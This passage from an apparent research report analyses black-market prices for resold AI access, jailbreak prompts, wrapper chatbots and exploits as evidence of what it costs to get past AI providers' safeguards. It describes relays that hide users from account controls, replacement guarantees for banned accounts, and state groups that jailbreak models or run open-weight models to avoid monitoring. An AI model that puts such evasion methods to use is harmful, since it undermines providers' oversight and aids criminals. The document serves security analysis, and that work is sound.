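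Regional restrictions create much of the demand. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, and Anthropic also requires a foreign payment card and phone number. ITPro reports that many of the buyers are in China and that the Chinese-language offers are larger and more numerous than the English ones. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes engineers and academics there who prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Qian adds students, professors and hobbyists to the list of users. She argues that US officials and Anthropic have missed this much bigger market of ordinary users while concentrating on a few Chinese AI companies that use large numbers of fraudulent accounts.

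Ordinary users' budgets and alternatives therefore strongly influence price. In mid-2026, according to the Chinese customer, the most reputable relays charged $7.50 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, cost $4.20 from its maker. Even if no one's safeguards changed, relays might have to cut their prices if GLM became cheaper or better at programming, and might be able to raise them if Anthropic released a much better model.

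Misuse has little effect on the price in such a market. Suppose a relay has 1,000 customers, ten of whom want help with cybercrime. If all ten left because Anthropic's filters became impossible to defeat, the relay would lose 1 percent of its sales and have no reason to change its price. If the number of criminal customers doubled, the effect on price would be just as small. An analyst watching the price would learn almost nothing about either change.

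The price still matters because attackers can buy on the same terms as everyone else. Criminal gangs and state-backed hackers also use stolen access. A relay that hides a student's identity from Anthropic also hides a criminal's, and Qian warns that a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon could use similar methods to avoid identification. If a working relay sells for $10 a month, an attacker needs to spend at most that much cash to get past account controls, even though buyers who wanted help with their code set the price.

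### Guaranteed access

Some sellers replace accounts that providers ban. Long reports that these sellers call this "guaranteed access" and supply new login details for free. Gizmodo's *There’s a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* describes a similar trade on Telegram, with money-back guarantees and round-the-clock support. If a seller offers the same account with and without a guarantee, the price difference is evidence of how often providers ban accounts.

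Suppose a month's access costs $10 without a replacement guarantee and $16 with one. The extra $6 covers replacements. If each replacement costs the seller $10, $6 pays for an average of 0.6 replacements a month, so an account would last about 1.7 months (1/0.6) on average.

This calculation assumes that the seller makes no extra profit from the guarantee. More generally, if G is the extra charge, e is the extra profit and c is what a replacement costs the seller, the expected number of replacements a month is

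b = (G − e)/c

The table shows how much the answer changes when the seller earns $2 from the guarantee or gets replacements for $4.

| Extra charge | Extra profit | Cost of a replacement | Replacements a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $0 | $10 | 0.6 |
| $6 | $2 | $10 | 0.4 |
| $6 | $0 | $4 | 1.5 |
| $6 | $2 | $4 | 1.0 |

The $10 replacement cost is probably too high, because $10 is also the retail price and a seller who makes a profit should be paying less than that for accounts. A lower replacement cost would mean that the same $6 implies more frequent bans, while any profit included in the $6 would imply less frequent ones. An analyst who knew neither the replacement cost nor the profit could not tell whether accounts lasted three weeks or two and a half months.

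Real figures are scarce. According to gogoduck912, accounts at relays that shared subscriptions typically lasted one to three months and replacements cost $7 to $20, so replacements would cost about $2 to $20 a month per account. A relay that had paid for a subscription in advance would also lose whatever remained of it. These figures are rough at best, because the article is anonymous and describes a business that Anthropic was disrupting at the time.

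The extra charge may be more useful than the number of bans. If the seller doesn't lose money on the guarantee, they expect to spend no more than $6 a month replacing accounts, and an analyst can infer this without knowing b or c. The charge is therefore a direct estimate of the ongoing cost that account controls impose. If the guaranteed price rose to $22 while the basic price stayed at $10, the likely reasons would be that providers were banning accounts twice as often or that new accounts cost twice as much. Either would mean that account controls had improved.

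This number can't be inferred from the prices of pooled relays. Poison Claude's customers never see which account handles a request, so they all get replacements automatically, and the price per token includes the cost. Only sellers of individual accounts can offer a version without the guarantee, but they may also give better accounts to customers who pay more, in which case some of the $6 pays for quality. A guarantee is also worth little if the seller disappears when a customer asks for a replacement.

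The figure is an average over all the customers who buy the guarantee, most of whom get banned for sharing an account or living in a country the provider doesn't serve. If 95 of every 100 customers need 0.5 replacements a month and the other five, who keep sending harmful requests, need 2.5, the average is still 0.6. At $10 per replacement, each of those five would cost the seller $25 a month in new accounts but pay only $6 for the guarantee. The other customers' payments would cover the difference, unless the seller identified the five and stopped serving them.

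## Fake offers and what they do to prices

A replacement guarantee is useful only if the seller first delivers a working account. Some sellers of jailbreaks, chatbots and access take the money and send nothing, and others send something much worse than they advertised. This fraud also affects how much honest sellers can charge and whether they stay in the market.

### How fraud drives out good sellers

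In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to explain how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. A buyer who can't tell a sound car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of sound cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale and makes buyers offer even less.

*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) applied this argument to online crime. Its version of Akerlof's model works just as well for jailbreaks. Suppose sellers' minimum prices are spread evenly between $0 and $100, depending on the jailbreak's quality, and buyers value each jailbreak at one and a half times its seller's minimum. If buyers could judge quality, every jailbreak would sell.

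If they can't, suppose the going price is $60. Only sellers with a minimum of $60 or less will offer anything, so the average minimum is $30 and the average jailbreak on offer is worth $45 to buyers. Nobody will pay $60 for it. Cutting the price to $45 makes the best remaining sellers leave, and the average value falls to about $34. At any price p, the average jailbreak on offer is worth

(3/2) × (p/2) = 3p/4

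which is less than p. Nothing sells, although there is a willing buyer for every jailbreak.

The model assumes that buyers can't inspect the product, sellers gain by exaggerating, good sellers can't prove their quality, and no warranty, regulator or reputation system protects buyers. Herley and Florêncio, who worked at Microsoft, thought these assumptions all held in the open chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers and bank logins. Participants called sellers who cheated them "rippers". Joining usually took only a username, so an accused ripper could come back under another name. In one study they cite, 22 percent of the card numbers posted on a channel failed a simple arithmetic check that every genuine number passes.

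They also discuss a proposal to ruin such a market deliberately. Suppose a stolen card number costs a thief $1.00 to obtain, sells for $1.25 and earns the buyer $1.50 on average. If thieves offer 1,000 numbers a day and somebody adds 1,000 worthless ones, the average number is worth 75 cents to a buyer. No thief will sell at that price, so trade stops, although the banks' defences are no stronger. Enough fake jailbreaks could likewise drive out the genuine ones without any improvement in an AI provider's safeguards.

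### What a low price can mean

Sellers offered card numbers with thousands of dollars of available credit for as little as 50 cents. Herley and Florêncio thought the price was more likely low because the numbers were worth little to buyers than because they were easy to steal. In their view, many were fake, banks blocked much of the fraud, and genuine numbers were hard to turn into cash.

Herley and Florêncio illustrated the effect of fakes with a card number that sells for $3.50. Victims lost about $350 per stolen card, so if banks prevent 90 percent of the fraud, a genuine number is worth $35. A buyer who wants to double their money needs to make $7 on average from each $3.50 purchase, so one number in five must be genuine and the other 80 percent can be fake. This estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If banks prevented 95 percent of the fraud, 60 percent of the numbers could be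 fake. Herley and Florêncio could not check their estimate because none of the studies they reviewed had observed a completed sale.

Distrust could lower the price of a jailbreak in the same way. Suppose a working jailbreak is worth $500 to a buyer who wants to double their money on average. That buyer will pay up to $200 if four in five offers are genuine but only $50 if one in five is, even though the safeguard is equally strong in both cases.

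The argument is less convincing for jailbreak prompts than for card numbers. A stolen card stops being useful once somebody has drained the account, so a thief who could use it gives up a lot by selling it for 50 cents. A prompt seller can sell the same text repeatedly and may do very well at a low price. A cheap prompt could therefore be a fake, a way past a weak safeguard, or a good method with many customers. Resold access can also be genuine and cheap, since the seller rarely pays for the usage.

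Buyers can't avoid fakes just by paying more, because a swindler can copy an honest seller's price or charge more. Distrust still lowers what buyers will pay across the market.

### Orders that never arrived

BLACKHATGPT, at $199 a month, was the most expensive of the 14 services in the 2023 survey by Lin and colleagues. Its website promised to email access automatically after a cryptocurrency payment, but the researchers paid and received nothing. They also paid for WormGPT, at €109 a month, and FraudGPT, at €90, and received neither. EscapeGPT, which was much cheaper, arrived and worked.

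Lin and colleagues also traced 84 payments, totaling $28,325, to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used between July and September 2023. The amounts matched the advertised prices, which is unusually good evidence that people paid what a seller asked. It doesn't show that they received anything, and other buyers complained on forums that they had not. The seller may have been a swindler, in which case a limit on the seller's spending based on this revenue would not show what finding a jailbreak costs.

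### The effective price

The effective price is what a buyer can expect to spend before a purchase works. Suppose that every offer costs p dollars and that a share q of purchases deliver. The buyer always makes one purchase, makes a second with probability 1 − q, a third with probability (1 − q)², and so on. The expected number of purchases is

1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … = 1/q

so the effective price is p/q. The same calculation turned a 4-cent Twitter account into a 40-cent one when nine out of ten arrived suspended.

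Lin and colleagues obtained seven services by paying and two as free copies. The seven purchases and three failures make about ten paid orders, and sellers delivered on 70 percent of them. A $90 service would then have an effective price of $90/0.7, or about $129. Ten orders is a very small sample, so the 95 percent confidence interval for q runs from roughly 35 to 93 percent, and the effective price could be anywhere from about $97 to $257. Even 35 percent is well above the 20 percent of genuine goods in the card example, so these sellers may have been more honest than the rippers.

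The formula assumes that failed orders cost the same as successful ones. If each failure costs L dollars instead, the expected outlay is

p + L(1 − q)/q

because a buyer suffers (1 − q)/q failures on average before a success. The three services that never arrived cost about $140 each at the exchange rates of the time, which raises the expected outlay for a $90 service to $150.

All three were monthly subscriptions. The seven successful purchases included source code and products priced in forum tokens, so the researchers received at most three of the six subscriptions they paid for. At that rate, a $90 subscription would effectively cost $180 or more.

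A delivered service may not work. Of the nine services the researchers obtained, only four produced code that compiled for at least half of the malware requests. If a buyer counts only services that meet this standard as successes, the share of successful purchases falls to 0.7 × 4/9, or 31 percent.

| What the buyer counts | Share of purchases that succeed | Expected outlay for a $90 service |
|---|---|---|
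| Asking price, no fraud | 100% | $90 |
| Any delivery | 70% | $129 |
| Any delivery, with failures at $140 each | 70% | $150 |
| Delivery of a monthly subscription | At most 50% | $180 or more |
| Delivery of a service that usually writes code that compiles | 31% | $289 |

These are averages for someone who chooses at random and keeps trying. A buyer who reads reviews should do better. Someone with only $90 to spend has a 30 percent chance of getting nothing.

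The effective price is a better guide than the asking price to what an attacker spends, because losses to fraud are part of the cost of circumvention, but it is not a better measure of the safeguard's strength. If fraud increased until only 35 percent of orders were delivered, the effective price would double from $129 to $257, even though the jailbreak would be just as easy to find. Clymer and colleagues describe a purchasing rule in which a developer buys any jailbreak a novice might be able to afford. A developer following this rule should compare the novice's budget with the effective price, and should expect to lose some money to fraud itself.

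### An ordinary model sold as a hacking tool

Some buyers receive a product that runs but lacks what they paid for. SecurityLab's *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* (2026), a Russian news article, reports on a study by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. The researchers found sellers asking $60 to $700 for access to general-purpose models that they advertised as specialised hacking AI.

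Analysts at Positive Technologies examined leaked source code from one of these services. It used an open-weight Mistral model that was instructed to play an AI without restrictions and drew its answers from publicly available articles on cybersecurity. The advertisements promised both automatic scanning of computers for open network ports and viruses that change their form to avoid detection, but neither function existed. According to *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a report in the Russian daily newspaper Коммерсантъ, the service only retold public material.

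More than 4,000 people had registered, and about 200 had paid. If each paid once, at a price within the study's range, the seller took in between $12,000 and $140,000. The model was free to download, and the seller did not have to defeat any commercial provider's safeguards. An analyst who knew only the revenue, however, could conclude that the seller might have spent tens of thousands of dollars finding a jailbreak.

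The leak also shows that user counts, which analysts need to estimate revenue, can far exceed the number of paying customers. Only about 5 percent of this service's registered users had paid. The others may have distrusted the seller or just been curious. At the same rate, Kriminal's 2,300 advertised users would include about 115 paying customers.

### Resellers that substitute models

Customers of a relay send requests to a named model but usually can't see which model answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether unofficial resellers supplied the models they advertised. They searched the code behind academic papers for resellers' web addresses and found 17 services, which 187 papers had used. Through each of three popular services, they bought access to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, giving them 24 combinations to test.

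The researchers identified the models by fingerprinting, which means sending carefully chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations, 11 (46 percent) failed. Three more matched the right model but gave answers unusually different from the official service's. In tests on models whose identity the researchers knew, the method was right 96 percent of the time and wrongly flagged a genuine model only 3 percent of the time, so few of the 11 failures are likely to be mistakes.

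One reseller charged the full official price for GPT-5, but the answers it returned most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Another charged 9 percent more than OpenAI for GPT-4o mini, and its answers matched those of a small Qwen model.

Even when resellers supplied the right model, it could perform badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but it scored only about 37 percent on a set of medical exam questions through the resellers, compared with 84 percent through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers saved money by limiting how much the model could reason before answering.

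Across the 24 combinations, the reseller's price relative to the official one did not predict how much accuracy fell. Because 24 cases are too few to rule out a modest relationship, the paper goes too far in concluding that price can't serve as even a weak signal of quality. But the two examples above show that a buyer can pay the official price or more and still get a substitute.

Resale prices are most useful for estimating the cost of getting past account controls, and substitution makes those estimates less reliable. A relay that advertises GPT-5 at 90 percent off but sends the requests to GLM doesn't need an OpenAI account, so its low price isn't evidence that OpenAI's controls are weak. The audit covered only three resellers popular with academics, in late 2025, so the 46 percent figure may not hold for relays in general or for sellers on criminal forums.

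The effective-price formula fits this kind of fraud poorly because it assumes buyers notice a failure and try again. If customers could check every model and abandon the fakes, 13 of the 24 combinations would pass, and a $10 subscription would have an effective price of about $18. But a customer who never notices the substitution pays $10 for a cheaper product.

Substitution can also make a good jailbreak look bad. The researchers tested published jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. One attack scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. Someone who bought a prompt from one seller and model access from another might blame the prompt seller for a problem the access seller caused.

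### How buyers protect themselves

Herley and Florêncio wrote about chat channels that anyone could join. Forums can make fraud harder. In escrow, a trusted third party, often the forum's administrator, holds the payment until the buyer confirms that the goods work. Many forums also settle disputes. Sophos found complaints about the seller of APEX AI in forums' arbitration sections, but all had apparently been resolved and the seller was still trading. Swindlers also benefit less from rejoining under a new name where admission takes months, as it did on the forum that Allodi studied.

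Reputation gave buyers some useful information in the 2023 survey. Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT consistently received good reviews, and the researchers obtained all four. But complaints about WormGPT and FraudGPT appeared on separate discussion pages, so buyers who read only the advertisements would have missed them. WormGPT's seller also had the oldest account in the survey, dating from January 2021, so an old account did not guarantee delivery.

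Reputations are also easy to fake or discard. Sophos saw two newcomers advertise access to AI models and quickly get endorsements from other forum members, but endorsements from accomplices look the same as those from satisfied customers. Rapid7 describes many small chatbots on Telegram as "scam-of-the-month" services, and says sellers use new names to rebuild their credibility after a service fails.

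Free trials are harder to fake. Three of the 14 services in the survey offered free copies, and the researchers obtained all three. None of the services that took the researchers' money and sent nothing had offered a free copy. XXXGPT cost $90 and its code rarely compiled, which a buyer could have learned from the trial before paying.

These protections work best for resold access, at least against sellers who deliver nothing. Software can check in seconds whether a key works, so an escrow agent can easily settle a dispute. But a successful check doesn't show how many other people have bought the same key or how soon the provider will cancel it. The checker may also be fraudulent. On one of the old chat channels, the commands for checking stolen cards did not work as advertised and may have been there to let the administrator steal the numbers.

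Checks are less reliable for finding out which model a relay uses. Independent testing sites have appeared, and some resellers display badges saying their models have passed verification. A relay can pass a test and switch to a cheaper model the next day, so a careful customer would have to keep testing.

Wrapper services can offer free trials without revealing their prompts, but the operator can use a better model for the trial than for paying customers.

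Buyers who can run an uncensored model themselves face little risk of fraud, since the file is free. The risk is greater for buyers who pay for access to a hosted copy sold under another name, as with the leaked service.

Fraud is hardest to prevent in sales of jailbreak prompts, because the seller can't show the text before the buyer pays. The seller can offer to run the buyer's question and send back the answer, but the answer might come from an uncensored model instead of the one the prompt is meant to defeat. Escrow also helps less, because the two sides may disagree about whether an unreliable prompt works, and the provider may patch the model against it before they settle the dispute. Fraud therefore distorts the prices of jailbreak prompts most, and these are the prices most closely tied to model safeguards.

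## What prices reveal about sophisticated actors

Correcting asking prices for fraud gives an analyst a better idea of what ordinary buyers spend. Sophisticated actors, such as intelligence agencies, have skilled staff, plenty of money and a strong need for secrecy, so they seldom depend on forum sellers. For them, prices indicate little more than a maximum cost. An agency can buy a working jailbreak for the same $50 as anyone else. But if the price is $50,000, or nobody is selling, the agency may still have found a method itself and kept it secret.

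The least an actor has to spend is

C = min(p + s, i)

where p is the effective price, s is the cost of exposing itself to the seller, and i is the cost of getting the same help in-house. For a novice, i is enormous and s is small, so C is close to the price. Now suppose that a wrapper service costs $100, that an agency would expect $50,000 of damage from letting the operator read its requests, and that its own staff could get the same help with 40 hours' work at $200 an hour. The agency will do the work itself for $8,000. It will still do so if the price of the wrapper falls to $10 or rises to $1,000. If better safeguards double the work to 80 hours, the agency's cost doubles to $16,000, and the price of the wrapper may not move at all.

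The exposure cost depends on the product. The seller of a jailbreak prompt hands over text and never sees how the buyer uses it. An agency that bought a $50 prompt through an intermediary might put s at a few hundred dollars, which keeps the ceiling low. The operator of a wrapper or relay handles every request, so a low subscription price is much weaker evidence of what the service would cost an agency once exposure is included.

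### Staff who can do the work

State-linked groups already do some of this work themselves. Google describes groups linked to China and North Korea that tried to jailbreak its Gemini model with their own prompts and used specialised security datasets to help find software flaws.

The best collection of cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a suspected Russian espionage group used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic links the group to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rebuilt it until they couldn't. Its Android spyware, however, was a rebranded version of an existing program.

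A group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, used Claude to look for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a product's maker. One of their automated processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The operators added the working exploits to a private collection, so these would not appear in any forum's price data.

In-house work can also require very little money. An Iranian actor used free Claude accounts to develop spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the actor still ended up with a working set of surveillance tools. An analyst who used the price of a criminal chatbot to estimate this actor's spending would have overestimated it.

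Doing the work in-house no longer requires a large staff, either. In spring 2026 a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties and related organisations, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic concludes that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. Its cases are the most notable it found, not a representative sample. But if AI lets one person do the work of a team, i falls for many attackers who would once have had to buy, and market prices describe fewer of them.

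### Methods worth keeping secret

A method that only one organisation knows is worth more because nobody has told the company that could fix the flaw it exploits. *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть* (Antipov, 2026) describes a lawsuit that shows how much this matters to firms that sell phone-hacking tools to the police. Magnet Forensics, a Canadian company, accused a former contractor of giving its work on a flaw in two generations of iPhone chips to a Spanish competitor. The competitor published research on the flaw in June 2026. Magnet complained that the publication had drawn Apple's attention to the flaw, and that a fix would sharply reduce the value of Magnet's tool to customers.

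An actor with a good jailbreak has the same reason not to sell it, and not to buy one that hundreds of other people are using. But secrecy protects a jailbreak less than it protects a phone exploit. The police can unlock a seized iPhone in their own laboratory, where Apple cannot observe them. A jailbreak is sent to the provider's servers every time somebody uses it, so the provider may notice it even if it has never been on sale.

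Running an open-weight model avoids this problem. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked group, UNC6508, of installing such models inside cloud systems it had broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) explains that the group could use its victims' computing power this way and avoid some of the monitoring by commercial AI services. The group has targeted North American universities and medical and military research organisations since 2023, and some of its intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year.

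If Google is right, UNC6508 paid nothing for the model or the computing. The forum member Trim suggested renting a server for $3 an hour, which puts a ceiling on what similar computing would have cost. The case doesn't show whether UNC6508 could have jailbroken a stronger commercial model. It may have tried and failed, or it may not have tried because it didn't think being watched was worth the risk.

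### What the seller can see

The third reason to stay off the market is that the seller may be watching. Okta points out that a relay's operator has "full visibility into prompts" and could sell them or leak them by accident. Poison Claude's operators gave little reason to trust that they could prevent leaks. They left part of their system open, which let Okta count their users, and they failed to hide the location of one of their servers.

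Intermediaries can expose customers who never used a black market. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, had been secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyse surveillance video of a particular person, including footage from cameras outside military facilities. That request went to Anthropic, an American company. DeepSeek did something similar with requests from someone handling data for an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry, and exposed working passwords for a government database.

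One criminal reseller, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole the customers' Anthropic logins. An intelligence agency that bought from this group would have let an unknown program onto its computers to save a few hundred dollars.

Some actors keep their most sensitive work on their own machines while using commercial models for the rest. A Chinese defence researcher ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude while building software for planning attacks on air defences. A consultant to Mali's intelligence service used Claude to help design a national phone-surveillance system, but the finished system runs on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which interrupted the design work but did not stop the system from running.

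### Sophisticated customers

Several organisations with a lot to hide have used relays despite their need for secrecy. The clearest examples are Chinese AI companies, which wanted Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba moved its requests to another, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. MiniMax, another Chinese company, set up its own relay through a shell company.

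Researchers with links to foreign states have also been customers. Anthropic investigated an AI platform that served dozens of life scientists, some of them at military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developers bought access from grey-market resellers for their own work. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days. In another case, a relay's customer used Claude to draft an application for poxvirus research at a state-associated laboratory, and finished it in about an hour.

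For organisations like these, the low prices of resold access are a reasonable upper limit on what it costs to get past account controls. They needed heavy usage or a way around a regional block, and they seem to have found exposure to the relay acceptable. Espionage and weapons work may be different, although the distinction is not always clear when the customer works at a military institute.

Skilled criminals can steal access instead of buying it. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment, took AI keys from several victims and used one key to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A stolen key gave them free computing, something to sell, and cover, because the activity appeared to come from the key's owner. The key's market price would show what the thieves could have earned by selling it, not what it cost them to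 steal.

The most useful evidence about how safeguards affect skilled users is what those users did when safeguards hindered them. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time. It gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded its attempts, and its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Separately, a researcher planning dangerous work on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, which Anthropic attributes to the filters on its stronger ones.

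Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or its Mythos-class models in the period, apart from one distillation case. This is encouraging, but it has several possible explanations. The safeguards may have stopped people, attackers may have found older models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed the misuse. The general public also had no access to the Mythos models. Attackers did want Anthropic's most advanced models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. He never got the model. Someone tracking only forum prices would not have learned of these attempts or their failure.

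### What exploit brokers pay

Software exploits offer a useful comparison because some brokers that supply governments publish what they will pay for zero-day exploits, which they resell to selected clients. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* lists the prices offered by Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, as of early 2026. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) records a dark-web advertisement for an exploit that supposedly gives full access to an iPhone's photos, messages and passwords.

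In-house costs are known for one exploit. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how the security company XBOW combined three previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser into an attack that runs code on a Windows computer when the user opens a web page. Google fixed the flaws and paid its top reward.

| Exploit | Amount | What the figure is |
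|---|---|---|
| iPhone, no action by the victim | $5 million to $7 million | Crowdfense's offer |
| iPhone, exclusive sale | $17,000 | Asking price, unverified |
| iPhone, non-exclusive sale | $900 to $3,000 | Asking price, unverified |
| Chrome, one click by the victim | $2 million to $3 million | Crowdfense's offer |
| Chrome, on loading a page | $250,000 | Google's reward to XBOW |
| Chrome, on loading a page | About $40,000 | XBOW's AI charges for the final version |

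Crowdfense would pay at least 290 times as much for an iPhone exploit as the dark-web seller wanted for exclusive rights. The products may not be equivalent, since the advertisement is vague about what the victim has to do. But Herley and Florêncio's argument about stolen cards applies even more strongly here. A seller with a reliable way into current iPhones could offer it to a broker for millions and would have no reason to sell it for $17,000. The exploit is probably fake or much worse than advertised, so the advertisement is not evidence that a government can hack an iPhone for $900.

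Exclusivity explains part of the gap between broker and forum prices. ForkLog notes that brokers do not tell the manufacturer about the flaw, so it stays usable, and that they can pay far more than the manufacturer's own reward programme. Even the dark-web seller charged about 6 to 19 times as much for an exclusive sale as for an ordinary one. That multiple is roughly the number of ordinary sales the seller would give up, so the higher price reflects the expected number of customers rather than how hard the flaw was to find.

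Some exploits sold on forums are expensive. EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* reports that the security company Kaspersky found 547 advertisements to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and September 2024. Exploits that let an attacker run code remotely cost about $100,000 on average, although Kaspersky warns that the market is full of scams. The absence of an advertisement is also hard to interpret. A study of the 2026 market, described in Antipov's *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (2026), found that some deals close in less than six hours, so a researcher who checks a forum once a day could miss them.

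The Chrome figures distinguish price from cost unusually well. XBOW spent about $40,000 on AI over six days, one-sixth of Google's reward and at most 2 percent of what Crowdfense offers for a similar exploit. The $40,000 understates XBOW's full cost because it excludes wages and the months of preparation before those six days. Crowdfense also asks for an exploit that gains higher privileges on the computer, which may take more work. Still, the researcher who built the final version says it would have taken four people six to nine months before AI. At $20,000 per person per month, their labour would have cost $480,000 to $720,000. An agency with such a team could have made the exploit for well under Crowdfense's price, with or without AI.

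### What exploit prices show about governments

Some prices are good evidence of what governments can obtain. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) rates official disclosures, leaked invoices and well-sourced journalism as more reliable price evidence than brokers' offers, which it rates above forum advertisements. Its better-supported examples include a €960,000 invoice from the Italian company Hacking Team to Sudan, payments totaling $61 million from Mexico to the Israeli company NSO, and $900,000 for breaking into the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California. These payments show that a government without its own experts can buy serious hacking capability, but they don't establish a minimum cost for a government that has them.

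Published offers are weaker evidence. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its top offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million, citing "high demand on the market", according to SecurityWeek. Phones had not become a hundred times harder to hack. CPO Magazine suggests that the broker may never have intended to pay close to $20 million, but also says that successful attacks now need several flaws where one might once have been enough.

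Offers can also be out of date. Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, told a reporter that a rival's price list was old and that the rival was probably paying more than it advertised. Cyber Security News quotes him as saying that brokers "just don't need to update" their lists. Zelenyuk was defending his own much higher offer, but he is right that a private buyer has little reason to keep a public list accurate.

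Some official bodies have nevertheless used these lists to judge security. When the broker Zerodium first offered more for an Android exploit than for an iPhone one, CERT-EU suggested in *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) that the reason was possibly that Android's security was improving relative to Apple's. That may have contributed, but Zerodium also cut its iPhone price by $500,000 at the same time, which it could equally have done because it already had enough iPhone exploits or because its clients had become more interested in Android users.

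None of these figures shows how many exploits a government has discovered on its own and is keeping. Jailbreak prices would have the same limitation if a broker began publishing them.

### Bounties and expert hours

The closest equivalent to a broker's offer for a jailbreak is a bounty from the model's developer. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeated their safeguards against helping with biological weapons. That would pay for nearly seven years of Xanthorox, the chatbot that runs on Gemini and costs $300 a month.

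Expert time is a more direct measure of what a skilled team would spend. At $200 an hour, the roughly seven hours AISI's experts needed for the harder of the two models they timed would cost about as much as five months of Xanthorox. An agency with one such expert on its staff would have little reason to subscribe. The hours can be much higher. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a set of Anthropic's newer defences, which would cost more than $340,000 at the same rate. That total covers many people with different skills, including everyone who failed, so it is not an estimate of what one good team would need. The team would not necessarily end up with a worse model, since Zhu and colleagues found in May 2026 that the strongest attacks reduce capable models' answer quality only slightly.

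Even $340,000 is far less than the millions brokers offer for a phone exploit. A government that can afford the exploit can also afford the search, and might pay for it if it thought the answers were valuable enough and couldn't get them from an uncensored model. A safeguard that takes experts months to defeat might therefore stop nearly all criminals but only delay a determined government.

Bounties are an imperfect price, partly because the company chooses the amount, which may depend on its budget or the publicity it wants. Participants don't have to buy stolen accounts or worry about the police, so they can find a jailbreak more cheaply than a criminal could. They also have to reveal the method, which an intelligence agency would pay to avoid.

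Whether a bounty is claimed also depends on the rules of the competition. Suppose 20 equally skilled teams compete for a $25,000 bounty that goes only to the first to find a jailbreak. Each team has at most a 5 percent chance of winning, so its expected prize is no more than $1,250, which pays for about six hours' work at $200 an hour. If the teams care only about money, they will all give up before the seven hours that AISI's experts needed for the harder model. The bounty would go unclaimed, even though a single expert could have found the jailbreak at a cost of less than a tenth of the prize.

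A bounty that somebody collects gives a better but still approximate indication of cost. XBOW's reward, for example, was six times its AI bill. Payment also doesn't guarantee that the finder is on the company's side. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted.

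## Estimating cost from few and unreliable prices

The researchers who have searched hardest have found very few prices from which to estimate costs, even those faced by ordinary criminals.

### How few prices there are

Lin and colleagues found 25 relevant listings among 13,353 in their 2023 survey (about one in 530) and 32 among 16,106 in their 2025 study of uncensored models (about one in 500). These ratios don't measure how much of the criminal market involves AI, because the researchers searched by keyword and then discarded most of the results. The 2025 search used the names of known uncensored models, so it would have missed sellers who did not name their model.

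The number of usable prices is smaller still. The 2023 survey's 25 listings covered only 14 services, and one seller posted 11 of the listings. Two of the services charged forum tokens, and four charged per message or a single fee, which leaves eight monthly subscriptions. At about $1.10 to the euro, these average $108 a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly $73 to $142 under the standard formula.

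The formula assumes eight independent draws from the market, but Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* traces three of the eight products (FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD) to a single seller. The researchers received only three of the eight, and the three they received cost $92 on average.

Much larger counts exist, but they contain no prices. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts more than 22 million posts in the first half of 2026 that discussed or advertised AI for criminal purposes. The figure includes conversation, advertising and spam, so it is evidence only of interest in AI.

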